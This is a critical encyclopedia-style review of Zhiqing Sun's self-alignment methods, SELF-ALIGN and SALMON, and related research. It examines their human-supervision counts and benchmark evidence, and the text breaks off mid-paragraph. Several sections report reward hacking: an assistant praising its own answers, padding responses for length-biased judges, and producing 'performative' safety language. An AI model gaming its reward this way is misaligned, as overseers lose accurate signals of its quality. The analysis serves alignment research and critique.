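# Limitations and criticisms of Zhiqing Sun's work on self-alignment with minimal human supervision

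## What did Sun's methods claim to do without, and what human input did they use?

Self-alignment is a family of methods for training a language model to behave as desired, mainly using its own outputs and judgements. People still write the rules and a handful of examples, but they do not write thousands of model answers or grade thousands of responses. In 2023 the computer scientist Zhiqing Sun and co-authors published two such methods, SELF-ALIGN and SALMON. A third paper, published in 2024, addressed the related problem of easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model has to do well on hard tasks after human supervision on easy ones only. The three papers are meant to show that people can supervise far less and still get a good assistant. How far this is true depends first on what counts as supervision.

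According to the online encyclopedia IQ.wiki, Sun joined OpenAI in June 2024 while finishing his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, then moved to Meta's new superintelligence lab in July 2025. He was still a research scientist at Meta in August 2026, when a Chinese news report on a colleague's resignation named him among the well-wishers (智东西, *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事*, 2026).

### Human feedback and its substitutes

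A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers have usually turned base models into assistants with two rounds of human work. In the first, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers fine-tune the model on them, which means they continue its training on this smaller, chosen set. In the second, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Developers use these marks to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses, and then use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

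*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that LLaMA-2-Chat, Meta's assistant of that year, was trained with 27,540 human-written answers and 1,418,091 human comparisons. Comparisons also become less useful as training changes the assistant, because its responses drift away from those on which the reward model learned. The assistant can then score higher without doing better work, a failure known as reward hacking. Developers respond by collecting fresh comparisons. Anthropic updated its reward models weekly, and Meta gathered new preferences every week over five rounds of training.

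AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model. Anthropic had done this in 2022 with Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and compares responses by written principles, but Anthropic applied it to a model that had already been through RLHF. Other groups trained small models on the outputs of ChatGPT or related models, and so relied indirectly on the human labour that went into those models. Sun's group set out to align a base model "from scratch", with no RLHF beforehand and no stronger assistant to copy.

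### SELF-ALIGN: answering by the rules, then removing the rules

The first attempt was SELF-ALIGN, which Sun, Shen and colleagues described in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). They applied it to LLaMA-65b, a base model from Meta, and called the resulting assistant Dromedary. The method has four stages.

The method starts by generating prompts. Sun and his colleagues took 175 handwritten instructions from an earlier method, Self-Instruct, and had the base model write similar ones, discarding poor or repetitive results. This produced 267,597 prompts. They also added 20 types of awkward request, such as questions that need real-time information or legal expertise. The base model proposed topics for each type and then wrote instructions on those topics, which produced another 99,121 prompts.

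In the second stage, the base model answers these prompts. Each prompt comes at the end of a long text that contains 16 principles and five worked examples. The principles are short rules for how the assistant should respond, such as admitting when it lacks knowledge or giving both sides of a controversial topic. The authors brainstormed the list themselves, borrowing from Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

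In one example of how the rules are meant to work, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. Sun and his co-authors wrote "internal thoughts" for the assistant, which say that the question concerns 2025 but the assistant's knowledge ends in 2021, and which select rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge). The assistant then applies these rules by giving its cut-off date, declining to predict, naming Joe Biden as president at the cut-off and advising the user to check a current source. Given five examples of this kind, the base model writes thoughts and then an answer for each new question. Its parameters have not changed at this point. It is only imitating the examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

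The third stage, "principle engraving", trains the pattern into the model. Sun's team removed the principles, examples and internal thoughts, then fine-tuned the original base model on the 258,878 pairs of questions and final answers left after filtering. The new model no longer needs the preamble, which had taken up about 1,800 tokens (word fragments) of every prompt.

The engraving step does not always work. Another of the five worked examples asks who Zhiqing Sun is, and the model answer explains that the assistant does not have specific information about everybody and asks for more context. Sun and his coauthors report that the finished Dromedary broke the candor rule when asked the same question, inventing a professor at Santa Cruz born in 1966.

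A fourth stage, called "verbose cloning", dealt with style. The engraved model gave very short answers and occasionally recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. Sun and his coauthors wrote a prompt describing an "extensive" version of Dromedary, used it to collect 358,777 longer responses from the engraved model, and fine-tuned the base model on those responses.

Each worked example served as a template for a quarter of a million training answers, so the number of lines is a much better measure of the authors' labour than of the examples' influence on the result. The example answer about the president opens with a disclaimer about being an AI language model, states what the model cannot do and then offers a numbered list. Several of Dromedary's published replies to harmful questions have exactly the same structure.

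### SALMON: a reward model that reads principles

SELF-ALIGN uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, but SALMON adds both. SALMON starts with LLaMA-2-70b, a newer base model, and fine-tunes it with a revised SELF-ALIGN prompt containing six worked examples. It then uses the fine-tuned model to judge its own responses.

The model writes two responses to the same prompt. It is then shown both, labelled A and B, together with one principle, and asked which response is better by that principle. The preference score is the difference between the log probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and to "B" as the next token. Because language models often favour whichever option is in a certain position, the question is repeated with the order swapped and the results are averaged.

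From these scores they build training data for an instructable reward model, one that reads principles along with the response and scores the response by them. For each prompt they draw several principles at random and turn some into their opposites, so that the reward model also learns to follow prohibitions. The preferred response is the one favoured by whichever sampled principle separates the pair most sharply. The reward model then learns from a standard preference loss:

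$$\mathcal{L}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_0,y_1,i)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RM}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two responses, and $i$ is the index (0 or 1) of the winner, so $y_{1-i}$ is the loser. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the collection of such comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each response a score $r_\theta$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into a probability. If the two responses score the same, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the winner scores 2 points higher, and rises to 2.13 if the loser does. Training lowers the average loss, which tends to raise winners' scores relative to losers'. In SALMON, the principles are part of the text that the reward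 model reads.

This formula does not include the source of $i$, so a label changes the parameters in the same way whether it comes from a paid annotator or from the model itself.

The last step is reinforcement learning against the finished reward model. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}},\;y\sim\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y|x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi^{\mathrm{INIT}}(y|x)\big)\right]$$

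The assistant in training, $\pi_\phi^{\mathrm{RL}}$, has parameters $\phi$ and generates a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ from the collection $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{RL}}$. $\pi^{\mathrm{INIT}}$ is a frozen copy of the assistant from before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities over responses have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes that change. Because of the minus sign in front, lowering the loss means raising the reward while staying fairly close to the starting point. Sun and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.02 and found that the best results usually came after 100 to 200 steps. For each prompt, they gave the reward model three randomly chosen principles and added bonuses to its score by fixed rules, including one for length. They named the final assistant Dromedary-2.

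One advantage over ordinary RLHF is that Sun and his colleagues could keep the same reward model when they saw the assistant exploiting it in early runs. They wrote new principles to correct the faults. Someone still had to read the outputs and notice what was wrong, which is also a form of human feedback, though it took very little work.

### The advertised count and the data sections

Both papers open with a table of the human input used by different assistants, and Sun's model has by far the smallest entry in each. The table below sets those advertised figures beside the other material described in the papers' data sections and appendices.

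| Method | Material from outside the model | Amount | In the advertised count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF-ALIGN | Seed prompts | 195 | Yes |
| SELF-ALIGN | Principles | 16 | Yes |
| SELF-ALIGN | Worked examples | 5 | Yes |
| SELF-ALIGN | Question-and-answer pairs from the Vicuna project | 910 | No |
| SALMON | Worked examples | 6 | Yes |
| SALMON | Principles (17 for SELF-ALIGN, 14 for SALMON) | 31 | Yes |
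| SALMON | Preferences from Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 160,000 | No |
| SALMON | Preferences from Stanford's SHP | 160,000 | No |
| SALMON | Prompts from ShareGPT | 90,000 | No |
| SALMON | Prompts from three other public collections | 60,000 | No |
| SALMON | Mathematics problems, without solutions | 7,500 | No |

Sun and colleagues describe SELF-ALIGN's human input as fewer than 300 lines, which is nearly right. The seed prompts, principles and examples come to 216 items, but this leaves out 910 extra pairs from Vicuna, a chatbot that its makers trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Including those brings the total above a thousand. However, Sun and colleagues used them, in modified form, to teach Dromedary to identify itself, and the pairs have little to do with how it handles a hard or harmful request. Nobody compared responses or wrote answers in bulk for Dromedary.

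SALMON lists 6 demonstrations and 0 preference annotations for Dromedary-2. Its data section begins by stating that all the training datasets are prompts without response demonstrations. Two paragraphs later, however, it reports that the reward model was first trained on 160,000 human preferences from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of comparisons between assistant responses, and 160,000 more from SHP. The reward model learned from the language model's own judgements only after this pre-training, which the paper says was meant to improve generalization and guard against reward hacking.

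The paper calls the SHP preferences "synthetic", although SHP stands for Stanford Human Preferences and its labels derive from Reddit users' votes on comments. Perhaps the term meant only that no annotator directly compared the two comments. The HH-RLHF half is still enough to show that the method used human preferences, because the paper itself describes that data as human. Its 160,000 comparisons are nearly five times the number OpenAI used for InstructGPT, according to figures in the paper's table.

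The prompts are a smaller issue. SELF-ALIGN generated its own, while SALMON used requests that people had typed, 90,000 of them from ShareGPT, a site for sharing ChatGPT conversations. SALMON kept only the first message of each conversation and discarded ChatGPT's replies. Prompts show what people ask, not how to answer, and the entries for rival systems also leave them out. Still, "from scratch" describes Dromedary better than Dromedary-2. The sixth worked example, which SALMON counts among those crafted by hand, also came directly from FastChat, the Vicuna team's software.

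The zero for Dromedary-2 is defensible mainly because nobody collected new preferences for it. HH-RLHF and SHP were public, and a developer can reuse them for the next model without further annotation. Sun and colleagues present this as a merit of their approach, since RLHF's need for fresh comparisons leaves existing open data underused. The figure for LLaMA-2-Chat also covers only the annotations that Meta newly collected, although Meta's reward models drew on open-source preference data as well. For these two models, then, the column consistently counts only new labels.

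The entry for another assistant, Guanaco, breaks that rule. Guanaco was trained on 9,846 samples from the public OpenAssistant dataset, and SALMON counts them all as human demonstrations. If reused public data counts, Dromedary-2 should have at least 160,000 in the preference column; otherwise, Guanaco should have zero demonstrations. The choice also affects Dromedary-2's ranking on the chatbot leaderboard AlpacaEval. SALMON places it first among models with fewer than 10,000 human annotations, but counting HH-RLHF would remove it from that group and put it behind LLaMA-2-Chat. This objection comes from comparing SALMON's own tables, not from an outside critic.

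### How much the human preferences contributed

SALMON's reward model reached nearly all of its final accuracy on one helpfulness test after pre-training on HH-RLHF and SHP alone, before it had seen any principles. The test set, which the paper calls Anthropic Helpful, consists of response pairs with a human verdict on which is more helpful. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the higher score to the response that the person preferred, so guessing would yield 50%. The pre-trained model scored 71.8%, and the finished version, with helpfulness principles in its input, scored 72.1%. Meta's helpfulness reward model, trained with all of Meta's private data, scored 72.0%.

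On this measure, the self-judgement stage added 0.3 points. This is only weak evidence against the method, because the test pairs come from HH-RLHF, which favoured the pre-trained model, and the later training was meant to make the scores respond to instructions. It succeeded in that. With safety principles in place of helpfulness principles, the same reward model's accuracy on the helpfulness pairs fell to 59.2%, whereas a fixed reward model cannot be redirected by a change of wording.

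Before reinforcement learning, and without the human preference data, Dromedary-2 agreed with the human verdict 68.4% of the time when shown the two responses and asked which was more helpful. So most of the ability that this test measures was already there, and the rise to 71.8% came with the human data. The comparison is rough, because answering a question and producing a trained score are different tasks. But it fits the appendix's admission that the self-labelling model "occasionally struggles to discern the more helpful response".

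SALMON asks whether AI feedback can "fully replace" RLHF for aligning a model from scratch, and it announces a "definitive confirmation". Dromedary-2 cannot confirm this, because its reward model was first trained on human preferences. The cleanest test would use an instructable reward model that had never seen HH-RLHF or SHP, but the paper lists no such model, so the claim has no support. The abstract also inaccurately describes the method as "using only a small set of human-defined principles".

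The narrower claim holds: SALMON removes the need to collect new human preferences for each new model and each round of training, which is the slow and costly part of RLHF. Even counting HH-RLHF, Dromedary-2 used about a ninth as many human comparisons as Meta collected for LLaMA-2-Chat. The version of Dromedary-2 from before reinforcement learning used none, because its training had not yet involved a reward model. It scored 6.9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chatbot test with GPT-4 as the judge, level with LLaMA-2-Chat. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 7.4.

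## Do the scores show alignment, or a strong base model and a helpful style?

A high benchmark score after self-alignment may come from the training, from ability the base model already had, or from a writing style that graders like. Sun's papers report scores for the base models alongside those for the self-aligned ones, and on some tests the two are nearly the same.

### HHH Eval before and after training

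HHH Eval is a set of about 200 questions with two candidate answers each. Roughly 50 questions each test harmlessness, helpfulness, and honesty, and the rest are categorized as "other". The model is given both answers and gets the question right if it assigns a higher probability to the better one. It does not have to write anything itself.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | Other | Overall |
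|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65b (base model) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Dromedary before verbose cloning | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Dromedary, final | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-2-70b (base model) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-2-70b after SALMON, helpfulness principles | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-2-70b after SALMON, harmlessness principles | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
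| LLaMA-2-70b after SALMON, honesty principles | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

LLaMA-2-70b scored 0.86 without any assistant training. Sun and colleagues noticed its high scores in a preliminary study, so they applied SALMON directly to the base model, in short runs of 20 to 50 steps. The three resulting models, none of which is Dromedary-2, had overall scores of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.88, depending on the principles.

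A score on so few questions is imprecise. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to the choice of questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86 \times (1-0.86)}{200}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. All three SALMON scores lie within one standard error of the base model's. Because the models answer the same questions, a direct comparison can be somewhat sharper than this, but the gain with the honesty principles still amounts to only about four questions. If just four answers had changed, chance alone would send them all in the same direction one time in eight.

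Sun and his co-authors nevertheless write that the helpfulness and honesty principles "effectively improve" the matching categories. Those gains are 0.02 and 0.03 on about 50 questions, or one or two answers each, and the honesty principles raised the helpfulness score as much as the helpfulness principles did. The largest change in any category was a drop from 0.88 to 0.77 in "other", which occurred with two of the three sets of principles. This reading comes from the paper's table, and no outside critic appears to have made the point.

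This doesn't show that SALMON fails. LLaMA-2-Chat, which was trained with more than a million human comparisons, also beat the base model by only two points, so the test leaves little room for improvement to show in a model this strong. HHH Eval is also poorly suited to the question because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix to SELF-ALIGN, it doesn't separate alignment from capability.

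The results were different for the older base model, LLaMA-65b. With the full SELF-ALIGN method, its overall score rose from 0.77 to 0.83 and its harmlessness score rose from 0.71 to 0.91, while the other categories hardly moved. The harmlessness gain is about ten questions out of 50, or roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. As a control, Sun's group fine-tuned the same base model on answers from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003, following the Alpaca model's recipe, and its harmlessness score reached only 0.76. Something in SELF-ALIGN, rather than ordinary instruction training, therefore produced the gain. But the next base model, LLaMA-2-70b, started at 0.91 on harmlessness, the same score Dromedary reached after SELF-ALIGN.

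### Ability that survived the training

On two tests of general ability, Dromedary-2 beat LLaMA-2-Chat but scored about the same as the base model. On TydiQA, a test of questions in many languages, Dromedary-2 scored 64.3, the base model 63.5 and LLaMA-2-Chat 27.9. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the base model scored 53.1 when answering directly, slightly ahead of Dromedary-2 at 51.4, while LLaMA-2-Chat scored 43.1. SALMON's advantage in these two cases came from largely preserving the base model's abilities, which is worthwhile because Meta's training evidently weakened its model considerably.

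Dromedary-2 did improve on its base model on other tests. Its score rose from 31.5 to 40.6 on HumanEval, a coding test, and from 57.7 to 66.3 on Big-Bench Hard when the models wrote out their reasoning first. These scores don't show whether the fine-tuning taught new skills or made existing ones easier to use.

In both papers, Sun and his co-authors list the base model's incomplete or outdated knowledge among the limitations of their methods, because a model that learns from its own answers has no source of new facts. They suggest connecting later versions to a search system. They also report that Dromedary-2 sometimes invents information and makes reasoning errors. They suspect the cause is the reward model, which started from the same fine-tuned model it was meant to correct.

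### How far a prompt alone can go

If most of the ability is already in the base model, a good prompt might bring it out without any training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, two months after SALMON appeared. They did not examine Dromedary, but one of their base models was LLaMA-2-70b, which Dromedary-2 is built on.

They first looked at what ordinary alignment training changes. They took answers from the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Where the two models differed, the tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Remember", or the opening words of a refusal. Differences also shrank as an answer went on. Once an answer had begun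 like an assistant's, the base model tended to continue it much as the chat model did.

Lin's group then wrote a prompt with a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three worked examples. They called this method URIAL. OpenAI's models graded the answers to 1,000 requests on six qualities, including safety, using a scale from 1 to 5.

| LLaMA-2-70b | Safety | Average of six qualities |
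|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Base model, URIAL with one example | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 5.00 | 4.67 |

In the second row, the description of the assistant and a single example about types of renewable energy were enough to raise the safety score from 1.50 to 4.88.

These figures also show why HHH Eval is a weak guide to behaviour. LLaMA-2-70b could pick out the harmless answer 91% of the time, yet without examples its own answers to harmful requests scored near the bottom of the scale. Lin's team ran the 70b models in a compressed form, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The base model could tell good answers from bad ones but did not use that ability until something prompted it to. On this evidence, a large part of what alignment training does is bring out an existing ability, which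 matters a great deal to users.

URIAL closely resembles the second stage of SELF-ALIGN, which also relies on a prompt alone. One can reasonably ask what the later fine-tuning adds, besides removing the need for the long prompt. Sun's group reports that the fine-tuned model beat the prompted one on alignment benchmarks, but the main results tables omit the prompted one. On the Vicuna benchmark, a set of chat questions, the group gave even the fine-tuned Dromedary two example conversations to improve its answers, though it also reports results without them.

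It is also unclear whether the principles or the examples produced the scores. The SELF-ALIGN paper leaves the obvious experiment, removing principles one at a time, to future research. Lin's results make this omission more serious because they show how much a few examples and a short description can achieve.

With the weaker LLaMA-2-7b, URIAL's three examples gave an average score of 4.33, below the chat version's 4.47, so the method works best with a strong base model. Lin and his co-authors say that coding, mathematics and similar tasks may still need training. They also wrote their examples to imitate the layout of ChatGPT's answers, with numbered points and a closing summary, and then had GPT-4 do most of the grading, so the 0.07-point lead is best treated as a tie. Still, a prompt of about a thousand tokens was enough to tie with LLaMA-2-Chat, which makes matching that model weaker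 evidence for a training method than it sounds.

### Smaller models that judge themselves

Sun's two assistants both came from base models with at least 65 billion parameters. Sun's group did not show that a much smaller model could supervise itself, and the results of later work on Constitutional AI, the approach most similar to Sun's methods, are mixed.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied Constitutional AI to Llama 3-8B. The model answered harmful questions, criticised its answers by written rules, rewrote them and trained on the rewrites. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the model's MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, and some answers ended in a loop of cheerful goodbyes. Zhang traced the loops to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers, which the model had copied and exaggerated. Zhang concludes that self-improvement emerges only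 in larger models, but the experiment included no larger model, and cleaner data might have prevented the loops. The run was also not pure self-alignment, since GPT-4o chose the preferred responses in the second stage.

*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) compared four assistants of 7 to 9 billion parameters using prompts alone. After disabling each model's refusals, the researchers had it answer 90 harmful requests, criticise its answers and revise them. The two models built on Llama produced far fewer harmful answers after revision. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often missed the harm altogether, and some critiques recommended ways to improve the harmful answer.

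Yet all four models did fairly well on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of recognising harm. LLaMA-2-70b showed the same gap between choosing a good answer and using that judgement. The comparison between model families is less reliable, because disabling refusals did more damage to Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5. Qwen-2.5 lost 20 points on a test of everyday moral judgement and finished close to guessing, so the procedure may have caused its poor self-criticism. The success of Sun's methods with two LLaMA models does not guarantee success with another base model, even one that passes the multiple-choice tests.

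### Truthful answers and uninformative ones

TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Dromedary scored 69 on the multiple-choice version, well above GPT-4, and Sun's group described this as a new record. They used a modified ranking approach, asking Dromedary separately whether each candidate answer was true or false and ranking the answers by the probability of "True". The rival models' scores came from OpenAI, so the comparison changes both the model and the scoring method, and it cannot show that Dromedary was more truthful than GPT-4. A fair comparison would have involved asking GPT-4 the same true-or-false questions.

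In the other version of the test, models write their own answers, and specially trained models judge whether each answer is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative. LLaMA-65b was truthful 57% of the time, against 72% for the final Dromedary. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose less, from 53% to 61%, so nearly half of the gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers. That proportion was larger before verbose cloning, when 74% of answers were truthful but only 57% were also informative. A habit of opening with a disclaimer would produce this pattern. The LLaMA figures come from Meta's paper, however, and the judging may have differed slightly.

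Dromedary-2 did better. Reinforcement learning raised its share of truthful answers from 89% to 98%, and its share of answers that were both truthful and informative from 75% to 84%, so this gain did not come from evasion. The SALMON paper calls the result a new state of the art. But Vicuna-13b, a model about a fifth of the size, also scores 84% on the combined measure in the same table.

### GPT-4 as the judge

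Both papers used GPT-4 to judge chat quality. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, reinforcement learning raised Dromedary-2's score to about half a point above LLaMA-2-Chat's. Dromedary-2 did worse than LLaMA-2-Chat on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of Text-Davinci-003. It won 88.32% of the comparisons, while LLaMA-2-Chat won 92.66%. With that many prompts, the gap is about three standard errors. SALMON reports the MT-Bench lead in its first table and the AlpacaEval deficit in an appendix, where it describes the deficit as slight. The abstract states that Dromedary-2 significantly surpasses LLaMA-2-Chat on "various benchmark datasets" and does not mention the AlpacaEval result.

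Length complicates both results. For general questions, SALMON's length bonus was equal to

$$5 \times \frac{\text{number of tokens in the response}}{1024}$$

Lengthening an answer from 300 to 600 tokens earned about 1.5 extra reward points. Under the preference loss used to train the reward model, a 1.5-point lead corresponds to about an 80% chance of winning the comparison. For reasoning questions, the authors reversed the sign of the length bonus and used a factor of 2, so longer answers lost reward.

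Sun and his colleagues say they added the bonus to help their unreliable self-labelling model. Earlier studies had found that users and well-trained assistants, including GPT-4, tend to prefer longer responses. The bonus therefore directly rewarded length, which GPT-4 was likely to favour as the judge. Lin and colleagues similarly argue, without measuring the effect, that AlpacaEval and other tests that ask for one overall verdict tend to reward length.

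Some of the MT-Bench gain may well come from length, then, but SALMON reports no run without the bonus, so there is no way to work out how much. The sample answers give mixed evidence. Asked about quantum superposition and entanglement, Dromedary-2 gave two compact paragraphs before reinforcement learning. Afterwards its answer was more than twice as long, with an unrequested list of applications and a closing summary. Another sample asked for the remainder when twice a certain number is divided by 4. Dromedary-2 answered 8, which is impossible, before reinforcement learning and correctly answered 0 afterwards. SALMON describes these samples as cherry-picked.

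The same bias toward longer answers may have helped LLaMA-2-Chat on AlpacaEval. In Lin's tests, its answers averaged 258 words, the longest of any model compared. Lin's team also found that human choices between pairs of answers agreed with the GPT-based verdicts 87.8% of the time, but a model judge can agree with people that often and still favour the longer answer when two are close in quality.

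These kinds of test had already given conflicting results for SELF-ALIGN. Verbose cloning, the stage that made Dromedary's answers longer, improved its ratings from GPT-4 but lowered its HHH Eval score from 0.85 to 0.83. Sun's group called this the "verbose tax" and reported the same pattern on several multiple-choice tests. The loss on HHH Eval alone is about four questions, too few to establish a real decline. But the scores do show that GPT-4's ratings could rise with no sign that the model had improved at picking the better answer.

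Human evaluation could have helped settle how much of the improvement was real. SELF-ALIGN and SALMON both left it to future work, though SALMON notes that it is often considered the gold standard. NeurIPS still selected SELF-ALIGN as a spotlight paper in 2023.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "performative alignment" for a model that has learned to repeat safety language without understanding it. The survey is discussing Constitutional AI, but one of Dromedary's published answers fits the description. When asked whether one can trust Asians, Dromedary said that, as an AI language model, it could not give a definitive answer. It then listed opinion polls on how many Americans would vote for an Asian-American president or viewed Asians favourably. The answer has the disclaimer and neutral tone of a careful assistant,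 but it treats whether an ethnic group can be trusted as a matter for polling. In the same set of samples, Text-Davinci-003 replied that people should judge each person by their words and actions.

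## Do written principles stop reward hacking, and do they settle which values the model follows?

Sun and colleagues use written principles both to stop reward hacking and to determine what the assistant values. A developer who sees the assistant exploiting the reward model can add a sentence that forbids the behaviour. On values, they claim "full control" over the reward model's preferences in SALMON's abstract. Their experiments show that a sentence can block one known exploit, but provide much less evidence about what happens when two values conflict.

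### Three exploits and three written remedies

In early training runs, the assistant developed three habits that raised its score. It gave high-level advice when the user needed a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and taught more than the user had asked for, such as by adding similar examples after solving a mathematics problem. Sun's team wrote a principle against each habit. The one against self-praise is "The AI should avoid commenting its own response".

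The team tested this remedy on the HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs, which people had already judged. They added a short passage to one response in each pair, calling that response helpful, natural, accurate, safe, detailed and specific. The paper does not state which response received the passage, but the scores make sense only if it was the one people had rejected.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary pairs | Accuracy with self-praise added |
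|---|---|---|
| Reward model after pre-training on human preferences | 71.8% | 56.3% |
| Finished reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Finished reward model, safety principles | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| Finished reward model, principles against known exploits | 69.8% | 89.8% |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning, asked which response is more helpful | 68.4% | 20.0% |

Writing a sentence that named the trick raised accuracy from 17.3% to 89.8% without retraining, while accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by only 2.3 points. This took far less effort than collecting new comparisons.

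The 89.8% overstates how well the reward model judges responses. The same model with the same principles got only 69.8% of the pairs right before a fixed passage of praise was added to each losing response. Adding the passage cannot have made the model a better judge of helpfulness, so the 89.8% mostly measures how reliably the model penalizes that passage.

The 17.3% is more worrying. After pre-training on human preferences, the reward model still chose correctly slightly more than half the time. Training on the model's own judgements then made it far easier to fool, probably because Dromedary-2, which supplied them, preferred the self-praising response in four pairs out of five. The wording may also have contributed, since the passage uses words from the principles, and a reward model trained to favour "natural" and "specific" answers may reward the words alone. On this reading of the table,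 which no outside critic appears to have published, the new principle fixed a weakness that SALMON's own training had largely created.

Someone also has to notice an exploit before writing a rule against it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they found the exploits by manual inspection, and they suggest automating the search. They do not report how often each exploit appeared before and after the remedies. The test on altered pairs shows that the reward model can penalize self-praise, but it does not show how much the assistant's self-praise declined or whether a fourth exploit emerged.

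### When the reward model lacks the facts

Unlike self-praise, an invented fact may not be visible in the text of a response. Sun's group ran into this problem in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), which appeared two weeks before SALMON. They used human preferences to train an assistant that answers questions about images, paying $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers looked for statements that the image did not support.

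In preliminary runs, the reward model sometimes missed such statements. It had started from the same fine-tuned model as the assistant, so it shared the assistant's difficulty in connecting text to images. Sun and his coauthors argued that collecting new comparisons would be expensive and might not fix this. Instead, they gave the reward model facts to check against, such as five captions of the image. They also penalized wrong answers to questions with a known answer, as well as length, because longer answers tended to contain more made-up details. SALMON, by contrast, rewarded length on general questions.

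Ordinary RLHF, without these additions, raised the assistant's score on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers about images, from 86.3 to 93.4. Its score on MMHal-Bench, a 96-question test of hallucination, stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the assistant exploiting the reward model with longer answers. With the captions and penalties, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. The improvement on the hallucination test is modest, and the captions may not account for all of it because they were added together with the penalties.

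The image project came before SALMON, so it was not a move away from SALMON's approach, but it does show a limit of that approach. Giving a reward model a principle against invented claims does not give it the knowledge needed to recognize them. SALMON's limitations section supports this point by suggesting that reward models be given external fact-checking tools.

### Later reward models that read rules

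In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object that SALMON's developers released the finished assistant but not the instructable reward model or its synthetic training data, which limited direct replication. They also say the developers never systematically tested whether the reward model could follow new and varied principles.

To test this, they wrote 200 principles, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with 150 of them and kept the other 50 for a benchmark. The reward model ranked responses correctly in 81.9% of pairs under the unseen principles. Qwen3-8B, the model it was trained from, scored 71.3%. GPT-4.1 scored 82.5%, but it was also one of four models whose consensus supplied the correct answers, which two human annotators then checked.

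A second test compared short, correct answers with longer, better-formatted wrong ones. All the judges received a principle that put accuracy above style and length. Conventional reward models were right between 35% and 56% of the time, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-8B and 84.4% for RewardAnything. So a written rule can counteract a bias towards length, provided the reward model has learned to follow rules.

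SALMON's training method may not be the best way to teach this. When Yu and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, a method they describe as similar to SALMON's, accuracy fell to 62.3%, below that of the untrained Qwen3-8B. The similarity is loose, because SALMON trained a 70-billion-parameter model to produce a numerical score, while Yu and colleagues' model wrote out its evaluations. The result is still a reason to test SALMON's reward model on new principles, but nobody outside the group can easily do so without the weights.

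More detailed rules have not ended reward hacking either. A rubric is a checklist of criteria. A judge model marks each one as met or unmet, and the marks become the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between a judge that gives credit for unmet criteria and a rubric that omits something important. To isolate the second problem, the researchers used a strong judge to train a model on medical prompts. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the model's responses with its responses from before training.

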